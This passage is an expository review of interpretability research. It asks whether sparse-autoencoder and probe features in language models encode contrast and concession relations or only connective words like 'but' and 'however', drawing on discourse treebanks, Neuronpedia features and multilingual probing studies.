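# Contrast, concession and argument structure inside language models: relation features or cue-word features?

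## Discourse relations, connectives and features in language models

A discourse relation is the way two stretches of text connect in meaning. "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen" joins a cause to its result. In "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed", the second clause rules out what would normally follow from the first, that Bob goes and eats. Connectives are words or phrases that mark a discourse relation, such as "so", "but", "because", "although", "however" and "for example". A relation marked by a connective is explicit. If there is no connective and readers have to infer the relation, as most readers can in "Bob is hungry. The canteen is closed", linguists call it implicit.

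In *Discursive Circuits* (2025), Miao and Kan gave a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, an opening such as "Bob is hungry" plus a connective, and had it choose between two endings. To choose correctly, the model has to compute something different after "but" than after "so". Researchers have found features inside such models, roughly internal signals, that respond to "but", "however" and similar words. The dispute is over whether these features only detect the words or track the rhetorical function the words usually serve. If they track the function, they should also respond when a sentence serves it without those words.

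### Contrast and concession

Much of the research takes its labels from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators have labelled the relations between clauses and sentences. Its third version has about 24,200 explicit relations and 21,700 implicit ones. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, defines contrast as a relation that highlights at least two differences between the situations it connects. For example, gold does well when inflation is high, while utility stocks do well when it falls. The assets and the conditions both differ, and neither fact is surprising given the other. Concession applies when one side leads the reader to expect a consequence and the other side denies it. In one of the manual's examples, the computer designer Seymour Cray had worked on a machine for more than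 six years but was still at least a year from finishing it.

The definitions of contrast and concession look far apart, but annotators had trouble choosing between them, so the PDTB team wrote a procedure. Annotators first look for two explicit differences. If they find fewer than two, the label is concession. If they find two, they try a paraphrase with "although", and the label is still concession if one side denies a causal expectation that the other raises. Only the remaining cases are labeled contrast. In the second version of the corpus, about 75% of the explicit cases in these two classes were labeled contrast, compared with 22% in the third version, largely because annotators reviewed the old cases under the new rule. A classifier trained to tell contrast from concession is therefore partly trained on that convention.

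The linguists Mann and Thompson had earlier defined concession differently, by its effect on the reader. Their definition, reproduced in full in *Ma(r)king concessions in English and German* (Grote, Lenke and Stede, 1995), splits the text into a nucleus, the part the writer is arguing for, and a satellite, the part the writer concedes. The writer does not deny the satellite and admits that it may seem incompatible with the nucleus, but regards the two as compatible. Recognising this compatibility increases the reader's "positive regard" for the nucleus. An example in the RST site's *Relation Definitions* is "Tempting as it may be, we shouldn't embrace every popular issue that comes along." The writer's admission that it is tempting makes the advice more persuasive.

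People concede to persuade, but Grote and colleagues found that they also do it to prevent a false inference or just to report something surprising, such as a snowless December in the Black Forest. They identified the same pattern in all these uses. A holds and normally implies C, but B also holds and implies not-C. In the case at hand the second implication is stronger, so not-C follows. For Bob, A is his hunger, B is the closed canteen, and C is lunch, which nobody mentions. To represent the concession itself, a reader or a model needs something to stand in for the unstated C, whereas detecting the word "but" doesn't require this.

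PDTB is one of several annotation frameworks, and the choice among them affects what a result can show. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), Mann and Thompson's framework, joins every unit of a document into a single tree and distinguishes nucleus from satellite. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) also covers the whole document, but it builds a graph, states its relations in a formal logic, and lets two units stand in several relations at once, as in "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", where the second sentence both continues the story and contrasts with the first. PDTB is local and relies on words by design: annotators attach each relation to a connective, or to one they could naturally insert, and build no larger structure. Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) compare the three frameworks in *eRST* and point out that RST and SDRT define their relations independently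 of any marker.

### Where the word and the relation come apart

Webber and colleagues count the senses of every explicit connective in the corpus. Of some 3,700 uses of "but", 3,063 mark concession and 618 mark contrast. Another 42 mark plain conjunction, mostly in "not only … but also" constructions whose first half is missing, and three mark an exception. The count excludes phrases like "nothing but rain", where "but" means "except" and connects no clauses. "However" also mostly marks concession, with 395 concessions and 95 contrasts. The uses of "while" are more evenly spread, with 205 marking only concession, 140 only contrast, 163 only time, and nearly 200 both time and contrast.

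Suppose a feature responds to every connective "but" and carries no information about anybody's expectations. In newspaper text like this, about 82% of the sentences that activate it will contain a concession, so a researcher who reads through them could easily mislabel it a concession feature.

Concession and contrast can also occur without a connective. *The Analysis of Synonymy and Antonymy in Discourse Relations* (Reig-Alamillo, Morales-González and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "It rained; the streets are dry." Readers infer a concession because they expect rain to wet the streets, and changing "dry" to "wet" turns the relation into cause and result. The paper's example of contrast is a pair of cities, one cold today and the other warm. English can also express concession without "but" or "although" through other constructions, such as the inversion in "Tempting as it may be".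 Even "and" can join clauses that stand in a concession. In one PDTB sentence, a company would suffer if it raised its bid and its forecasts failed, and the annotators recorded the conjunction and then added an implicit "yet".

Grote and colleagues observe, however, that writers signal the vast majority of concessions explicitly, and Reig-Alamillo and colleagues cite work in which contrasts and concessions carry connectives more often than positive causal relations do. The cue word and the relation therefore usually appear together in ordinary training text, so a model that learned only the word would still identify the relation correctly in many cases.

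Removing the connective does not remove every shortcut, because a system could still detect a contrast from opposites alone, such as "cold" and "warm". Reig-Alamillo and colleagues report a hand-coded analysis that found opposites in 16% of implicit contrasts, compared with 5.2% of explicit ones. A cue word is any word that correlates with a rhetorical function and that a model could detect without representing the function. Connectives are the most obvious cue words, and much of the evidence comes from experiments that insert, reuse or remove them.

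### A short argument

Arguments put these relations to work. Take this one:

> The canteen should open on Sundays. Forty people work the weekend shift, and the nearest shop is two miles away. Sunday staff would cost more, but the extra lunches would cover it.

The opening sentence is the claim, the statement the argument defends. The weekend shift and the distant shop are evidence, statements offered to support the claim, which some authors call premises. The last sentence concedes an objection about cost and then answers it. RST defines evidence by its effect on the reader, much as it defines concession. The reader may not believe the claim firmly enough, but finds the evidence credible and believes the claim more after reading it.

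Evidence is easy to confuse with cause, since "because" can introduce both. In "The canteen is closed because the cook is ill", the illness is the cause of the closure. In "The canteen must be closed, because the lights are off", the lights being off is a reason to believe the canteen is closed. PDTB has a separate label for this second use, Cause+Belief, but annotators gave it to "because" only twice in more than 800 uses. The label's rarity is probably due partly to newspaper style. Still, a feature that responds to "because" in such text will mostly be responding to causes, even if it might also be useful for following an argument.

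The two pieces of evidence form a list of reasons. Each supports the same claim, and neither supports the other. PDTB's definition of conjunction fits this well, since it requires both sides to bear the same relation to some third situation. RST has a List relation, in which the reader recognises the items as comparable. PDTB once had one too, but dropped it because in practice annotators could not tell it from conjunction. The wording gives little help in identifying a list of reasons, because "and", which marks conjunction more than 6,000 times in the corpus, can join either two reasons for a claim or two events in a news story.

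### Reading and changing a model's internal numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation can be pictured as a point or an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Models that generate text from left to right compute each activation only from the current token and the ones before it. At "but" in the sentence about Bob, the activation can therefore carry information about his hunger, and perhaps about the lunch one would expect, but none about the closed canteen. If the model represents the whole relation at all, it does so at a later token, so an experiment limited to the connective can miss it.

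The simplest method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a sentence's label, such as concession or cause, from the model's activations. A typical probe computes $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. High accuracy on new sentences means that the activation contains information that predicts the label. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that this does not mean the model uses the information. A simpler problem for discourse relations is that if every concession in the data contains "but" and every cause contains "so", the probe can score perfectly by detecting those words.

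A probe finds what its labels ask for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for structure with no labels at all. The method is a response to the fact that individual neurons, the single numbers in a network, often respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely reason is that models pack in more concepts than they have neurons, so that each concept is a direction across many neurons. An autoencoder tries to recover those directions by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few of them. The first half, the encoder, works out how strongly each feature is present:

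$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are the learned weights for feature $i$, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction, $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a fixed offset, and $F$, the number of features, is much larger than the number of dimensions in $\mathbf{x}$. Training minimises the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes newer versions that enforce this more directly, either by zeroing any strength below a learned threshold or by keeping only the $k$ largest. From here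 on, "feature" means one of these learned directions, with a strength at each token.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features have no labels, so people or other models guess what each one means from the texts where it is most active. Templeton and colleagues then checked whether the concept is present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. They had more difficulty measuring whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. That measurement is more informative for discourse relations, because a feature that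 detects only the word "but" will usually be active where there is a contrast or concession, yet it will be inactive on "It rained; the streets are dry," which has no "but".

Lamsiyah and colleagues state as a general requirement that a feature for a grammatical distinction should keep tracking it when the words change, which a feature for a word need not do. They also warn against inferring too much when a feature doesn't activate, since a concept can be split over several features, or a more specialised feature can take over part of its range. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how well autoencoders work.

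Steering means changing a feature's strength while the model runs and watching the output. To move feature $i$ from strength $f_i$ to $f_i'$, one adds the difference along its direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Written this way, the edit doesn't change the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the change in output comes from the edit and not from reconstruction error. Suppose someone strengthens a supposed concession feature after "Bob is hungry" and the model writes "but". Strengthening a feature for the word "but" alone would do the same. It would be better evidence of a concession feature if the model then denied something that Bob's hunger would lead one to expect.

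Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Miao and Kan run the model on "Bob is hungry, but", where the right ending is the closed canteen, and on "Bob is hungry, so", where Bob goes and eats. They then repeat the "but" run with the value on one internal connection $e$ replaced by its value from the "so" run, and measure

$$g(e) = L(x_{\mathrm{but}} \mid e \leftarrow e_{\mathrm{so}}) - L(x_{\mathrm{but}})$$

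where $L$ is the model's score for the ending that suits "so" minus its score for the ending that suits "but". A large positive $g(e)$ means that this one connection pulls the model back towards sending Bob to lunch, so it must carry something that distinguishes the two runs. The prompts differ only in the connective, however, and what the connection carries could be the relation or simply the identity of the word.

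A patch can also mislead about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction had two parts. One correlated with the concept but could not affect the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The patch changed the answer through a path that the model had not been using. Conversely, a component that the model uses can appear unused, because removing it changes nothing if another component does the same job.

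The findings from these methods have three competing explanations. The first is that the features detect words, and seem to represent contrast or concession only because "but" and similar connectives regularly occur with those relations. The second is that models encode the relation itself, in a form that persists when the connective is changed or removed. The third is that no single feature holds the relation, because the model computes it across many components at once. Miao and Kan looked for this kind of structure in their search for circuits.

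## The case that these features detect words

For most explicit relations in a newspaper, a reader could name the kind of relation from the connective alone. Pitler and Nenkova (2009), in *Using Syntax to Disambiguate Explicit Discourse Connectives in Text*, measured how often this works. They used the second version of the Penn corpus, which has 18,459 explicit relations and 100 connectives, and its four broadest classes: Comparison (which includes contrast and concession), Contingency (which includes cause), Temporal (timing) and Expansion (one clause elaborates on the other). A simple classifier that saw only the connective picked the right class 93.67% of the time. Adding grammatical information raised this to 94.15%. Human annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time, so there was hardly any room to improve.

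Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, and rewards representing a relation only when that improves prediction. If "but" nearly always signals a comparison, a model can get most of the benefit by detecting "but" and learning what tends to follow it. Even if these features only detect words, the model could still understand that Bob will miss lunch, because other parts of it may combine the word detector's output with his hunger and the closed canteen.

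The 94% figure leaves out implicit relations, though, and it doesn't measure how well contrast can be distinguished from concession, because Comparison includes both.

The word alone is also a poor guide to whether it connects clauses. "Or", for example, does so in only 2.8% of its occurrences. When Pitler and Nenkova tried to separate connective uses from other uses, they got 85.86% accuracy from the word alone, 92.25% from grammar alone with the word hidden, and 96.26% from the best combination of the two. The most defensible version of the view is therefore that the features detect a word in a certain grammatical position, which is still much less than detecting a denied expectation.

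Some of the remaining errors involved "but" and "and". In one sentence, a company said that Spanish authorities still had to clear a price "but" that it expected approval by the end of the year. The classifier labeled this Comparison instead of Expansion, the annotators' label. In another, imports rose 20% "and" exports grew 18%, which the annotators had labeled Comparison. Errors like these are rare enough in ordinary text that they would barely lower a word detector's accuracy.

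### "But" and "however" in GPT-2

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page, or dashboard, for each feature of many autoencoders. A page gives one or more short labels, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the tokens that the feature promotes, meaning those it makes more likely to come next. The promoted tokens come from the model's weights. For feature $i$ and token $t$, the score is roughly

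$$s_i(t) = \mathbf{u}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction and $\mathbf{u}_t$ holds the weights that the model uses at the very end to score token $t$. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, found that many features promote or suppress recognisable classes of tokens.

GPT-2 small is a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it is tiny by current standards. *GPT2 Small SAEs* describes the autoencoders behind the model's best-known dashboards. These autoencoders have about 25,000 features per layer and were trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Neuronpedia gives feature 6868 in layer 1 two nearly identical labels, one of which is "transition words indicating a contrast or concession". The feature promotes "theless", "notwithstanding" and "nevertheless", and it is active on 0.005% of tokens.

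Feature 6868's label is hard to reconcile with how rarely the feature is active. According to Neuronpedia, a layer 8 feature for the word "but" is active 17 times as often, on 0.086% of tokens. A feature for contrast and concession in general should be active at least once in most of the sentences where "but" connects clauses. Feature 6868 probably detects a few rare words such as "nevertheless".

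Feature 9246 in layer 5 has one label about "connecting words indicating contrast or contradiction" and another about the word "However". Neuronpedia lists "tons", "chers", "lers" and "chery" as the tokens it promotes most. These make no sense after "However", but they turn "But" into "Buttons", "Butchers", "Butlers" and "Butchery". The layer 8 feature for "but" promotes the same kind of fragment, including "tered", as in "buttered". Since these fragments are unrelated to concession, the features must at least partly encode the word itself, including its spelling.

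The other promoted tokens are mostly words that tend to follow the connective. Feature 9246 promotes "interestingly" and "importantly", as in "But interestingly". Neuronpedia lists nearly the same tokens for a layer 6 feature, so the two are probably one signal passing through successive layers. Neuronpedia also has a layer 7 feature with two labels, one about punctuation that signals contrast and one about the word "However". This feature promotes "unlike", "according" and "despite", which often follow "However" and a comma.

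This evidence does not prove that the directions carry only the word. The activation at "but" has to contain the word's identity, since "but" is the input token there, and the same direction could also carry information about the relation that later layers use. A list of promoted tokens would not show this.

### Early and late layers in newer models

The same kinds of feature appear in newer and larger open models. Most of the Gemma pages use autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind (2024) released for its Gemma 2 models.

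| Neuronpedia page | Label (shortened) | Active on | Effect on the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 3 | the word "however" | 0.080% | raises "however", Italian "però", French "cependant" |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | contrast or exception | 0.301% | raises "but", Spanish "pero", Vietnamese "nhưng" |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | the conjunction "but" | 0.137% | raises "but", "pero", "yet" |
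| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | phrases that signal contrasts or exceptions | 0.311% | raises "But", "However", "Nonetheless" |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | contrast or condition | 0.542% | raises fragments of computer code |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 24 | the word "however" | 0.086% | raises "However", Italian "Tuttavia", German "jedoch" |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 | the word "however" | 0.076% | lowers "however" and "therefore" |
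| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50 | pronoun + but + following word | 0.072% | raises "soon", "also", "still" |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 31 | however, therefore, contrast, consequence | 0.020% | raises "however", "therefore" |

The layer 3 feature in Gemma-2-2B seems to encourage the model to write "however", which would be odd just after it has read the word. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer a way to understand this. They separate the tokens that a feature recognises from the tokens that it promotes. The recognition score uses the encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the numbers $\mathbf{e}_t$ with which the model first represents token $t$:

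$$r_i(t) = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_t$$

Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so $\mathbf{e}_t$ and $\mathbf{u}_t$ are equal. In its autoencoders, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ also point in similar directions. An early feature that recognises "however" will therefore appear to promote "however" too. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors for both, which may be the only reason "nevertheless" appears on the page for feature 6868.

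Llama-3.1-8B uses separate numbers for recognising and predicting words, and its features shift from mostly recognising words in early layers to mostly predicting them in late ones. Liu and Deng counted the features whose top tokens form a coherent group. By the recognition score, such features are very common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model. By the promotion score, they start near zero and make up more than half of all features in the last layer.

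The late Llama feature for "however" fits the word view well. It lowers the chance of another "however", and it lowers "therefore" almost as much, along with the German "daher" and the Italian "quindi", which also mean "therefore". We would expect this if the feature marks the place for a connective as taken, but there is no obvious reason for a contrast feature to affect all these words in the same way. The layer 31 feature in Gemma-3-27B also treats "however" and "therefore" alike, but it promotes them. The two words occupy the same place in a sentence, even though they lead to opposite endings after "Bob is hungry".

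The layer 12 feature in Gemma-2-2B is harder to explain as a word detector. It promotes "But", "However", "Nonetheless" and equivalents in French and Japanese. These words have little in common except their function, so the feature would have to detect a class of words with similar uses rather than a single word. A model could learn such a class just because its members appear in similar contexts. Unlike a real contrast feature, this one would then stay inactive when no member of the class is present.

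One feature seems to separate two uses of "but". Neuronpedia labels this feature, in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, "contrastive conjunctions that indicate a divergence or comparison in ideas", but it promotes "also" and its equivalents in Finnish, Polish and Spanish. It probably responds to "but" in "not only … but also", where the PDTB annotators recorded a conjunction and no contrast. The feature could pick out this use by detecting "but" after "not only", which takes more than detecting the word alone but doesn't require representing what the two clauses mean.

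These pages come from searches for labels about contrast, so they can't show how common each kind of feature is. The model may also have relation features whose labels nobody would think to search for.

### How a feature gets its label

Language models write most of these labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program runs the model on a large body of text and records how strongly the feature is active at each token. It then selects a handful of passages, mainly those with the highest activations, and gives them to another language model, called the explainer. The explainer writes a short description of what the passages have in common.

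If the feature detects "but", nearly all the passages will also contain a contrast or concession, so "the word 'but'" and "contrast or concession" are both accurate labels. The label on the page depends on the explainer. The top passages are unlikely to include text that could distinguish the two labels, such as "nothing but rain", which has the word without a contrast, or "It rained; the streets are dry", which has a contrast without the word.

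The standard check on a label has the same weakness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. A model asked for sentences with a contrast or concession will almost certainly use "but" or "however" in most of them, so a feature that detects only those words would still pass with the label "contrast or concession".

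Explainers also see text that the model had not yet processed when the feature activated. An explainer for the "but also" feature in Gemma-2-9B wrote that it is especially active when words like "also" come after "but". The explanation presumably reflects a regularity in the passages, since the activation at "but" can't depend on a later word. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in Gemma-3-27B, "However, followed by contrasting information", raises the same problem. If the feature is active at "However", the model has not yet processed the contrasting information.

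The top passages can also be a poor sample of the feature's activity. Neuronpedia labels a transcoder feature in Qwen3-4B "However", but the feature is active on 3.328% of tokens, about one in 30, which is more often than "however" appears in any ordinary text. (A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input.) A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B has a label about "contrasting or contradictory statements", but it overwhelmingly promotes the word "see", and a different labelling method on the same Neuronpedia page produced "for details, see".

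Comparing labels can expose some of these mistakes. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked similar features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small and found wrong labels by looking for linked features whose descriptions didn't match. Comparing a feature's label from top passages with its label from promoted tokens can also help. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed their tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. In the rest, one label generalised or completed the other.

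A feature's top passages and promoted tokens can mislead even when considered together. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features with similar top passages about the colour green and promoted tokens that were all related to green. Both were active when they asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other, which turned out to be about the codes that computers use for colours, did nothing. The work is preliminary, but the problem applies to both sides of this dispute. Two features with identical top passages and promoted tokens for "however" could differ in the same way, with one affecting only the wording and the other carrying the contrast to later layers.

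### Connectives the model has yet to write

Most of the features described so far respond to a connective already in the input. Others raise the probability of a connective that hasn't appeared yet, and these are harder to explain as word detectors. A feature that is active before "however" appears can't be detecting that word, so something in the earlier text must have activated it, possibly a contrast that the model represents or predicts.

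The AI safety organisation Apollo Research has published a dashboard for a direction in GPT-2 that promotes "However", "Although" and "Whereas". Unlike an ordinary autoencoder feature, the direction can take negative as well as positive values. It is strongly active on pieces of the name "Shree Swaminarayan Temple" and on words such as "functions" and "Key", with no connective nearby. It also promotes "Additionally" and "resulting", which mark an addition and a consequence. At a few tokens it suppresses all of these words instead. It looks more like a signal for formal prose, or for a place where a new clause could start, than a signal for contrast.

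Punctuation explains another case. Neuronpedia lists a feature in layer 11 of GPT-2 small whose label is about phrases "ending in a full stop". The feature promotes "Anyway", "Yet" and "Nevertheless", but also "He", "His" and "Surely". All of these words can start a sentence, and a full stop is as easy to detect as a connective.

Feature 525 in layer 5 is more selective. Its two labels on Neuronpedia, from different explainers, are "sentences containing contrasting statements or opinions" and "instances of punctuation and their frequency of usage". The feature is active on about 1% of tokens, and the ten words it promotes most include "however", "albeit", "though" and "although". That is more contrastive words than one would expect from a general punctuation feature. But the top ten also include "huh", "please" and "etc", which share no rhetorical function but often follow a comma.

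Sentences that put the connective last could separate the two explanations. In "It rained all night. The streets are dry, though", the model has read both halves of the concession by the time it reaches the comma. Replacing "dry" with "wet" removes the concession and makes "though" odd, but leaves the punctuation unchanged. A feature that only detects commas should be equally active in both versions. If feature 525 were consistently stronger at the comma in the version with the concession, across many such pairs, supporters of the word view would need to find another cue that differs between the versions. Neuronpedia's list of promoted tokens can't answer this, because it comes from the feature's fixed weights and is the same for every sentence.

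## The case that models encode the relation itself

If one probe can recognise concessions in English, Spanish and Turkish, it can't be relying on the word "but", because Spanish marks them with words such as "pero" and "aunque", and Turkish uses different words again. Similarly, a probe that works on RST, PDTB and SDRT corpora probably isn't just reproducing one team's annotation conventions. People who think that models encode the relation itself infer that the internal numbers must carry something more abstract than particular words, and that the relation is the obvious candidate.

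In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on 23 models. They concluded that the models generalise discourse information across languages and frameworks, especially those trained on many languages. Earlier probing studies had used much smaller models and fewer languages.

### The first discourse probes

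Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, tested whether a probe could recover a document's rhetorical structure from a model's activations. They ran an automatic RST parser on about 40,800 film reviews and computed 24 numbers for each review. Eighteen were counts of relations, including contrast, and the rest described the shape of the parse tree and the length of its units. They trained probes to predict these numbers from each layer of six models. The probes worked best on BERT, which reads the text on both sides of each word, and two of its close relatives. They did much worse on GPT-2.

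Zhu and colleagues also tested a baseline that replaced the activations with random vectors, one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors gave the probe information about which words a review contained, but not about their meaning or context. Some layers of GPT-2 and two other models predicted the rhetorical structure less well than this baseline, and so did the average of all GPT-2's layers.

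In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Koto, Lau and Baldwin trained probes to choose, from a list of 15, a suitable connective for two clauses or sentences. Success on this task is harder to explain by word detection, because the connective is missing from the input. Across seven models, the layers that did well on it also tended to do well at predicting RST relations, even though the two tasks used different data. GPT-2 was again among the weaker models. Larger models may represent more, which is a reason for caution about the GPT-2 features for "but" and "however".

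A third early study used attention weights instead of a trained probe. Each of a model's attention heads assigns weights that determine how much information a token takes from each of the others. Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, built discourse trees from these weights by joining stretches of text that attend strongly to each other. On an RST newspaper corpus, the trees from BERT's best head scored 35.7 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators' trees, compared with 25.5 for an untrained copy of the model and 72.0 for a parser trained on annotated trees. BERT therefore learned something about which parts of a document belong together. But the trees have no relation labels, so they can't show whether it distinguishes a contrast from a cause.

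### One probe for thirteen languages

Eichin and colleagues also used attention. They reasoned that earlier tokens can influence a later prediction only through attention, so anything the model computes about how two clauses relate has to involve it. Their data came from DISRPT, a collection that puts corpora from different frameworks into one format. It had 224,281 relation instances from 26 datasets in 13 languages, though more than half were English. Each corpus had its own labels, which they mapped to a single set of 17. One of these, adversative, covers both contrast and concession.

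Let $X_{ij}(k,l)$ be the attention weight between tokens $k$ and $l$ in head $j$ of layer $i$. For two spans of text, $I_1$ and $I_2$, they kept only the largest weight between the spans and the largest weight within each one:

$$C_{ij} = \max_{k\in I_1,\; l\in I_2} X_{ij}(k,l) \qquad\qquad D^{(m)}_{ij} = \max_{k,l\in I_m} X_{ij}(k,l), \quad m = 1, 2$$

In the sentence about Bob, $C_{ij}$ is that head's strongest link between any token of "but the canteen is closed" and any token of "Bob is hungry". A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer yields $3LH$ numbers, or 3,072 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 of each. These numbers form a vector $\mathbf{a}$, the input to a two-layer classifier:

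$$\mathbf{y} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_2\tanh(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2\big)$$

This probe's input doesn't include the words, the activations, or which tokens the largest attention weights belong to. That strengthens the case for relations, because the probe can't read a connective's identity directly. The weights may still carry that information indirectly. If some head attends strongly to words like "but", its largest weight will be high whenever such a word is in the span.

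For comparison, Eichin and colleagues trained DisCoDisCo, an earlier system that had won a competition on this task. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning DisCoDisCo changes the language model's own weights.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on BLOOM-560m | 38.1 |
| Probe on Llama-3.2-1B | 46.3 |
| DisCoDisCo, one model for all datasets | 47.9 |
| Probe on Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-70B | 56.1 |
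| Probe on Qwen2.5-72B | 56.9 |
| Probe on Aya-23-35B | 58.2 |
| DisCoDisCo, a separate model for each dataset | 65.7 |

The probe on Llama-3.2-3B slightly beats DisCoDisCo, the fine-tuned system, and the probe on Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages, beats it by 10.3 points. These margins overstate the probes' strength, because DisCoDisCo does badly when one model has to handle every dataset. When each dataset gets its own model, DisCoDisCo beats every probe.

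Mixed training has the opposite effect on the probes. On Aya-23-35B, a probe trained on all 13 languages matched or beat probes trained on a single language in most cases. The gain was 6.9 points for Turkish and about 2 points for Mandarin, Farsi and French. A probe trained only on English still reached 49% on Spanish, 48.2% on Portuguese and 45.3% on French.

Eichin and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each layer of Aya-23-35B. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. In the later layers, it fell by almost half for Turkish and Thai. The researchers connect this pattern to earlier work suggesting that multilingual models compute in a space shared between languages in their middle layers. If so, the information that transfers best is in the part of the model that depends least on any one language's vocabulary. We would expect roughly this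 if the model represented the relation, though a shared representation of connectives might produce it too.

### What transfer between languages rules out

These results are good evidence against the crudest form of the word view, in which everything depends on individual words like "but". They are much weaker evidence against a version in which the model recognises a class of connectives across languages. Some of the Gemma-2-2B features promote "but" together with its equivalents in other languages, which suggests such classes exist. If Aya has a similar signal and its heads attend to "pero" as they attend to "but", a probe trained on English will work on Spanish even if nothing in the model represents a denied expectation.

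A study of Japanese shows that a system can do equally well in two languages while depending heavily on a connective. In *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to label relations in chats between people building structures in Minecraft. They trained one version on the English chats and another on a Japanese translation. Both reached an F1 score (which combines how many relations a system finds with how often it is right, with 1 being perfect) of 0.79 overall and 0.76 on contrast.

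Tomisaki and colleagues then deleted the Japanese word "demo", meaning "but". In this test, which supplied the correct labels for earlier relations, the contrast score fell from 0.73 to 0.11. Of 46 contrast predictions for clauses with "demo", only two remained. In another test, they hid the content of every clause before the one to be labelled, which they left intact. The English version's contrast score stayed at 0.77. Without the earlier content, the system was presumably relying on "but" or something else in the later clause.

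Fine-tuning encourages shortcuts, so Llama 3 may well encode more about contrast than these parsers used. The dependence on a connective was also unusual, since deleting "dakara" ("so") changed almost none of the predictions for the relation it usually accompanies. But the study does undermine the inference that a system must represent the relation if it works equally well in both languages.

Thai is an exception in the results for Aya, with the single-language probe beating the multilingual one by 3.2 points. Eichin and colleagues suggest that this is because the Thai dataset is fairly large, contains only news and has only explicit relations, so there is always a connective to narrow down the options. Thai was also by far the easiest dataset for the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025), by Ju, Wu and colleagues. The model scored 96.73% on it, compared with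 an average of 71.28% over 38 datasets. The Thai data use only 12 of the 17 possible labels, which also helps.

### Scores with and without a connective

Apart from Thai, the benchmark mixes explicit and implicit relations, and Eichin and colleagues did not report accuracy on them separately. This matters a great deal. Suppose that a classifier reads only connectives and gets 80% of explicit relations right, and that it gets 25% of implicit ones right by always guessing the most common label. With the numbers of explicit and implicit relations in the third version of the Penn corpus, its overall accuracy would be

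$$\frac{0.80 \times 24{,}200 + 0.25 \times 21{,}700}{24{,}200 + 21{,}700} \approx 54\%.$$

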